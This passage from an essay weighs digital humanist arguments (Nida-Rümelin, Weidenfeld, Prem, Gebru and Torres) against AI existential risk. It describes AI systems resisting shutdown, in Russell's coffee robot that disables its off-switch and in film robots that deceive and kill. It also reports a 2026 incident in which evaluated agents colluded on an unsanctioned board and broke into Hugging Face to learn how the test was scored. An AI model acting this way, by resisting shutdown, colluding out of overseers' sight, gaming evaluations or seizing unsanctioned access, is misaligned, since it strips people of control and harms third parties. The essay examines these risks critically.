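Decisions about children are harder. Sorgner argues that there is no moral merit in playing "genetic roulette", so parents and doctors should intervene. Jürgen Habermas had objected in 2001 that people whose parents chose their genes might no longer be able to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. This objection is close to the book's central idea and more persuasive than the appeal to natural limits. It arguably applies to genes chosen to produce a concert pianist, which would reflect someone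 else's plan for the child's life, but not to resistance to a disease, which would leave the child as free as before to choose a life.

### A divided society

Chapter 19 also reports the fear that enhancement will split society into people who can afford to reach a higher level of human development and people who can't. Unequal access is a familiar problem with good schools and new medicines, and the usual remedy is public funding. Enhancement could be worse because, if the rich could buy better memory or concentration, they could use it to earn more and buy the next improvement, and genetic changes would pass to their children. Whether this happens depends on prices and what the technology can do, so the fear is a reason for public funding and caution rather than a general ban.

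Sorgner answers the charge of injustice indirectly, by proposing that the state collect everyone's personal data, sell it to companies in anonymous form and spend the profits on public health insurance. This might pay for some treatments, but he doesn't explain how it would prevent a division between enhanced and unenhanced people. It would also give the state a great deal of information about its citizens, and the afterword lists people's control over their own data among the achievements digital humanists should defend.

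### What is special about people

Some doubts about the book's picture of human beings come from within digital humanism. Erich Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and an editor of both Vienna volumes, reviews the movement in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024). He writes that humanists have mostly looked for the essence of human beings in features such as reason, language, creativity or consciousness. The same features come up in debates about AI, and he cites Nida-Rümelin's essay as an example. Prem would prefer to start from *humanitas*, in the sense of kindness and care, and from people's relations with one another, their environment and machines.

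Prem also finds an "inherent paradox" in the idea of digital humanism. Computer science offers a general model of practically everything, including living beings, which implies that humans and machines are equivalent. Digital humanists work with this science but want to reserve a special place for people. The paradox seems milder than Prem suggests, because a model of something needn't be the thing itself, as with a computer simulation of a storm. But Prem is right that digital humanists still have to explain how humans and machines differ.

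A list of features is a risky basis for human dignity. If people matter because they can reason, every advance in AI looks like a threat to their standing, and the standing of infants and people with severe dementia is already unclear. Nida-Rümelin can reply that he is asking what people already take for granted when they give each other reasons and hold each other responsible, not looking for an essence. He takes this approach from the British philosopher Peter Strawson. But he still ends up with a list of three features, so Prem's worry remains. Prem's alternative is not much safer. People also form attachments to chatbots, so he would need a way to tell which relations matter morally.

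Prem still accuses transhumanists of a "deficit perspective", of seeing people as weak and in need of technical repair, and he asks by what measure their improvements would be improvements. They can answer in many cases, because someone who wants to hear better or live longer in good health already has a measure. The question is much harder when the change would produce a being with quite different wants, because that being's satisfaction would be little evidence of whether the change was good for the person who underwent it.

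### Eugenics and the pursuit of AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a similar charge against the people trying to build AGI. Longtermists hold that our actions' effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres group longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four other movements, whose initials make up the acronym. They argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI go back to Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. There is certainly a historical link. The biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed the term "transhumanism" in 1957, called the search for a eugenic policy "not only an urgent but an inspiring task", as quoted in *Umbau*.

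Like Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, Gebru and Torres trace a modern ambition to an older movement, and Huxley's views can't settle whether today's transhumanists are wrong. But Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Evidence could confirm or refute these claims, and if they are true, they matter whatever Huxley thought. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mainly object to what they see as a mistaken idea of what human beings are, and that objection is much harder to test.

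In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym draws attention to assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects it to wipe out humanity unless research stops. Both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the seven movements as a single ideology, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky's prediction is also a problem for the book's account, in which Silicon Valley promises a digital paradise.

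It's also hard to show that these ideas drive the pursuit of AGI. They did play a part. The founders of the AI company DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI. But a company that expects to earn a fortune from AGI has a motive to build it whether or not anyone there cares about transhumanism.

The two critiques lead to different demands. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to work on systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that digital humanism "does not want to put the brakes on technological progress". They mainly want people to stop mistaking software for a mind. Gebru and Torres would have the same objections to AGI even if everyone agreed that it had no mind.

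## Whether these arguments tell against existential risk

### What the authors say about the warnings

In the introduction to *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) without describing his argument or saying where it goes wrong. The one reason they give for setting digital humanism apart from "the apocalyptics" is its trust in human reason. They reject the euphorics because of the limits of digital technology, a subject that takes up far more of the book.

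A person can trust human reason and still take the warnings seriously. In the interview that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld quote, Hawking describes the future as a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in using it, a race that wisdom could win. Metzinger's concern doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper he co-wrote, argues that risks on this scale deserve serious attention even if their probability is low. It also covers superintelligence and artificial consciousness in separate chapters, whereas Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld move from one to the other within a few lines.

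Two later remarks sound like dismissals of existential risk, but neither argues against it. In chapter 18, the authors think the apocalyptic vision is probably as unfounded now as it was with earlier technologies, but they are discussing job losses. In chapter 3, they discuss a line from *Ex Machina* in which the inventor Nathan predicts that AIs will one day look back on people the way people look at fossil skeletons. They read this as an expression of "masochistic fantasies about the extinction of Western civilization". As with the wish for immortality, they guess at a motive and don't address whether the prediction is true.

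It is hard to find any public position that Nida-Rümelin has since taken on AGI, extinction or the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) advertises an interview in which he discusses whether there should be a moratorium until all ethical questions are clear, but it doesn't include his answer. His comments on ChatGPT are mostly about other things. In a newspaper article that bidt summarises, he and Dorothea Winter call chatbots "plagiarism machines" and discuss the ethical problems of using them. A machine that could only copy phrases would be unlikely to threaten humanity, but since the mathematical proofs of 2026 this is no longer a good description of the best systems.

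Anyone who wants a digital humanist case against existential risk therefore has to reconstruct it from what the authors say about other subjects. The arguments from missing agency, myth and the rejection of consequentialism are such reconstructions, and the authors might not endorse them. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms comes from other writers.

### Software that wants nothing

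The most natural argument against existential risk is that a machine would have to want something, such as power or survival, to take over. Software only simulates wanting, so there is no danger of a takeover.

The argument fails even if software wants nothing, because a takeover doesn't require wanting in this sense. Bostrom defines a superintelligence by its performance, as an intellect that far exceeds people's in virtually every field of interest, and explicitly leaves open whether it would have experiences. In a note he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have genuine intentionality, but adds that the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. He needs only goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that reliably steers towards some outcome. Staying in operation, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources usually help to bring about that outcome, whatever it is. A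 very capable system might therefore resist people who try to switch it off, even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

Stuart Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off. Suppose its program assigns the value 1 to delivered coffee and 0 to everything else. The robot has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and a 5% chance of being switched off first. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Disabling the switch raises this to 0.9, so a program that always picks the option with the highest expected value will disable it, even if it has no fear of death.

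Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe the same kind of program in chapter 6. The engineer chooses the values and probabilities, and the system does whatever maximises expected value. They say that even Deep Blue wins without knowing the rules of chess. Russell makes much the same comparison. He argues that if someone inspected a program and found that it would carry out a plan to destroy humanity, learning that it was also conscious would not change the prediction.

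A better objection is that today's AI models aren't built like the coffee robot. Developers train them on text and feedback rather than writing down a value for every outcome, so how far the models behave like maximisers is an empirical question. The authors' account of machine learning gives little reassurance, though. They explain that developers decide in advance which results they want, but even the programmer may be unable to tell which rules the system has developed to get them. The developers would then know what they had rewarded, but not what the system would do in situations that never came up in training.

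Russell doesn't think that AGI is sure to arrive soon. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that he saw a 75% chance that the AI bubble would burst, because what the systems could do at the time wouldn't earn enough to justify the investment. In the other 25% of cases, he expected breakthroughs to produce AGI systems more powerful than people, with no solution for controlling them. His worry is about power and control and doesn't involve the machines' inner life.

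### Ava, VIKI and HAL

The authors' own readings of films supply good examples of danger without a mind. In *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava has learned to interpret and imitate facial expressions from data that her creator, Nathan, took from the world's phones. When she finds out that he plans to switch her off, she makes a young programmer, Caleb, believe that she loves him. He helps her escape, and she kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in to starve. The authors insist that she feels nothing and merely acts out her program, since Nathan programmed her to want freedom. But they also write that she uses her knowledge of people "to achieve her own goal". If she has no mind, this can only mean that her behaviour is directed towards getting out, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

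VIKI, the central software in *I, Robot*, confines people to their homes, and the household robots under her command shoot those who fight back. Her makers gave the robots laws that require them to protect human beings, and she concludes that humanity will destroy itself unless the robots take charge. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld trace her mistake to consequentialism, because she sacrifices the freedom and lives of some people so that others survive. Russell would add that her makers gave a powerful machine an objective that didn't match what they intended.

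Russell hopes to solve the problem by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that no algorithm can replace moral deliberation. If they are right, engineers can never program a machine with adequate moral judgement, and a very powerful optimiser would be more dangerous than Russell thinks.

The third case is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which refuses to let the astronaut Dave back on board because he might jeopardise the mission. Dave tries to reason with HAL, but the authors explain that HAL is programmed to complete the mission "and that's all". They read the film as a warning that people will unleash hell on earth the day they give software the power to decide over life and death. This is almost as gloomy as what the apocalyptics say. The obvious remedy is never to give software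 that power. Like the manifesto's rule that people should make decisions affecting human rights, this works only as long as software has no more power than people choose to give it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

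A digital humanist will object to the word "motive", but it can easily be replaced by saying that the agents' behaviour steered towards information about the scoring. The incident then still shows harmful goal-directed behaviour, and leaves open whether any of the agents understood what it was doing. The distinction between simulation and realisation is important for pain, because a program that simulates pain may feel nothing. It does not help the victim here, because a program has broken into a real computer if it carries out all the steps of doing so.

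The incident proves much less about extinction. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, so attacking computers wasn't far from their assigned task, and people remained in overall control. People were also able to investigate it, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". That gives some support to the argument that people will have opportunities to step in before a catastrophe, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues call Checkpoints for Intervention in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2025). This argument is probably the best way to spell out the digital humanists' trust in human reason. But a checkpoint is useful only if people notice in time and are willing to stop, and hundreds of agents had already joined this attack.

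On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state sued the company rather than its agents, as digital humanists would want. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject a proposal in a draft report for the European Parliament to treat robots as "e-persons" with duties of their own. They point out that people decide how a self-driving car will behave when they decide on its program. They think this holds for learning systems too, because people choose the training examples and decide when the system has learned enough.

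They are right that responsibility should stay with people, whatever the court decides about OpenAI. But this principle doesn't show that the risk is small. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works best when they could pay for the damage, and nobody would be left to sue them after an extinction.

### Myths and false alarms

The authors place today's robots in a long line of artificial beings, from the clay people of Prometheus and the Golem to Frankenstein's creature. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel and wipe out humanity. The authors suspect that such myths take on new technological forms but stay the same at their core. Torres takes a similar view of longtermism in Menhard's interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*, which presents longtermism as the central school of thought of technology entrepreneurs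 such as Elon Musk. Together, these points suggest that both the fear of AI and the Silicon Valley ideology are old stories, the first about doom and the second about salvation.

A fear or a hope can have old roots and still be correct. But if people would expect machines to rebel whether or not there was any danger, their expectation is no evidence of danger. That is a fair objection to someone who got the idea from a film, but it doesn't affect the argument about the coffee robot, which a reader can check without having heard of the Golem. The authors also admit that "concrete technological options" now give the old myths new life. They mention Captain Kirk's folding communicator in *Star Trek*, which Motorola turned into a real mobile phone decades later.

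The history of false alarms is a slightly better argument. People have predicted disaster from many new technologies, and humanity is still here, which is a reason to start out sceptical. But the record is less informative about extinction than about jobs. Economists can check how many past forecasts of mass unemployment came true. Nobody can look back on a correct forecast of human extinction, so survivors will only ever find false alarms, however great the danger was.

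Sarah Spiekermann, who teaches business informatics in Vienna, asks for evidence instead. In Profil's *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), she complains that none of the prominent people issuing warnings has explained what in their data points to a superintelligence soon. She says she might be less sceptical if one of them had. This is a much better objection than the one from myth, because it can be answered with new facts. Relevant evidence since then includes proofs of open mathematical problems and an attack on which a large group of agents worked together. This evidence should make a sceptic less confident that superintelligence is far off, though it doesn't show that it is near.

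Nowotny, a sociologist of science who co-wrote the manifesto, distinguishes apocalyptic speculation from serious concern in the debate on generative AI. She herself complains that there is no approval procedure for new models and no protocol to limit the damage while companies try them out. A warning about loss of control can belong in either category, depending on the reasons behind it.

### Adding up lives

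Some of the best-known arguments for giving priority to existential risk conflict with the authors' ethics. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 (100 million) lives in expectation, so even a tiny reduction seems to outweigh almost anything else a person could do.

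Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject such sums in principle. They hold that every form of consequentialism is unacceptable because it ignores what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. A person may give up something now for her own future, since it is her life, but nobody may impose a similar trade between different people. Doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs could save several other patients, and a judge may not convict an innocent man to deter many crimes.

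Many philosophers would reply that saving more people is still better when no one's rights are at stake. But even if the authors are right, they have removed only one reason to care about extinction. About eight billion people are alive now, and each has a right to life. The authors write that this right protects everyone against the decisions of third parties as well as of the state, and that no advantage to others, however great, can outweigh a violation of it. A company that builds a system which might kill everyone endangers all these people without their consent. By the authors' reasoning, it can't justify this by pointing to the diseases the system might cure for others.

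But every driver also endangers other people without asking them. Suppose that building a certain AI system carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. In Germany, a person's chance of dying in traffic in a given year is roughly 1 in 30,000, so the AI project would be about 300 times as dangerous to each person as a year of traffic. Each person could object to that risk on her own behalf, without appealing to the total number of lives at stake. Road users also benefit from one another's freedom to drive, under rules that voters can change, whereas a few companies would decide about AI for everyone.

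This comparison doesn't settle how small a risk has to be before people may impose it on others. A ban on all such risks would rule out driving and most of medicine. Nida-Rümelin co-wrote a book on the ethics of risk, *Risikoethik* (2012), but *Digital Humanism* comes closest to the question in its chapter on self-driving cars, where it argues that it's unfair to program a car to injure an innocent bystander to protect people who caused the danger by walking into the road. By the same reasoning, it seems unfair for companies that choose to gamble to make everyone else bear the possible harm. This supports strict limits on dangerous projects, but it doesn't establish exactly how much risk is acceptable.

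The rejection of consequentialism also limits what people may do to prevent extinction. The authors say that VIKI, who claims to be saving humanity, would be wrong to take away people's freedom even if she did ensure the survival of many. A government that locked up innocent researchers to stop AGI would be making the same mistake. But inspecting laboratories or refusing to license a dangerous system no more violates anyone's rights than the approval procedure for a new medicine does.

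Digital humanists also have reason to worry about outcomes in which nobody dies, because existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People could live in comfort then, but they could no longer decide together how to live, and much of what Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call human authorship would be gone. The two could not accept this, even if everyone were happy enough that a utilitarian might.

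### Present harms

Many critics in German-speaking countries object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, but they don't argue that extinction is impossible. Urs Gasser, an expert on the governance of digital technology at the Technical University of Munich, gives one of the clearest statements of this objection. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he criticises the open letter for turning the debate towards AGI and away from present problems such as misinformation and bias. He would rather have a technical inspection agency for AI.

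Swoboda and colleagues treat the Distraction Argument as one of three common arguments in the media against the existential risk perspective. The critics they name include Gebru and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. It is odd to find these two on the same side, since Gebru wants companies to stop trying to build AGI and Meta has been one of the companies trying.

The argument needs at least three premises. Attention and money for AI policy are limited, talk of extinction takes them away from present harms, and present harms deserve them more. The first is plausible, but there is some evidence against the second. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about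 those risks, but not less worried about immediate ones. These results don't settle whether talk of extinction would affect the choice of a ministry that can afford only one new department.

The third premise depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people can do about it, so the distraction argument has to assume that the risk is small or that nothing useful can be done yet. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction within twenty years will say that bias in hiring software is the distraction. Neither side should need to call the other's concern a distraction, because many of the remedies are the same. An inspection agency of the kind Gasser wants could test a model both for bias and for its ability to attack computer networks, and strict liability would cover damage from either.

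The two concerns sometimes conflict. Mühlhoff (2026), in *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, sees the real dangers of AI in the growing ties between technology companies and the state, and in the use of AI to sort people. One proposal for keeping AGI safe is to concentrate its development in a single project under government supervision. That might slow a race between companies, but it would also create the kind of alliance Mühlhoff fears. A digital humanist who takes both dangers seriously would have to ask who could still inspect such a project from outside and shut it down.
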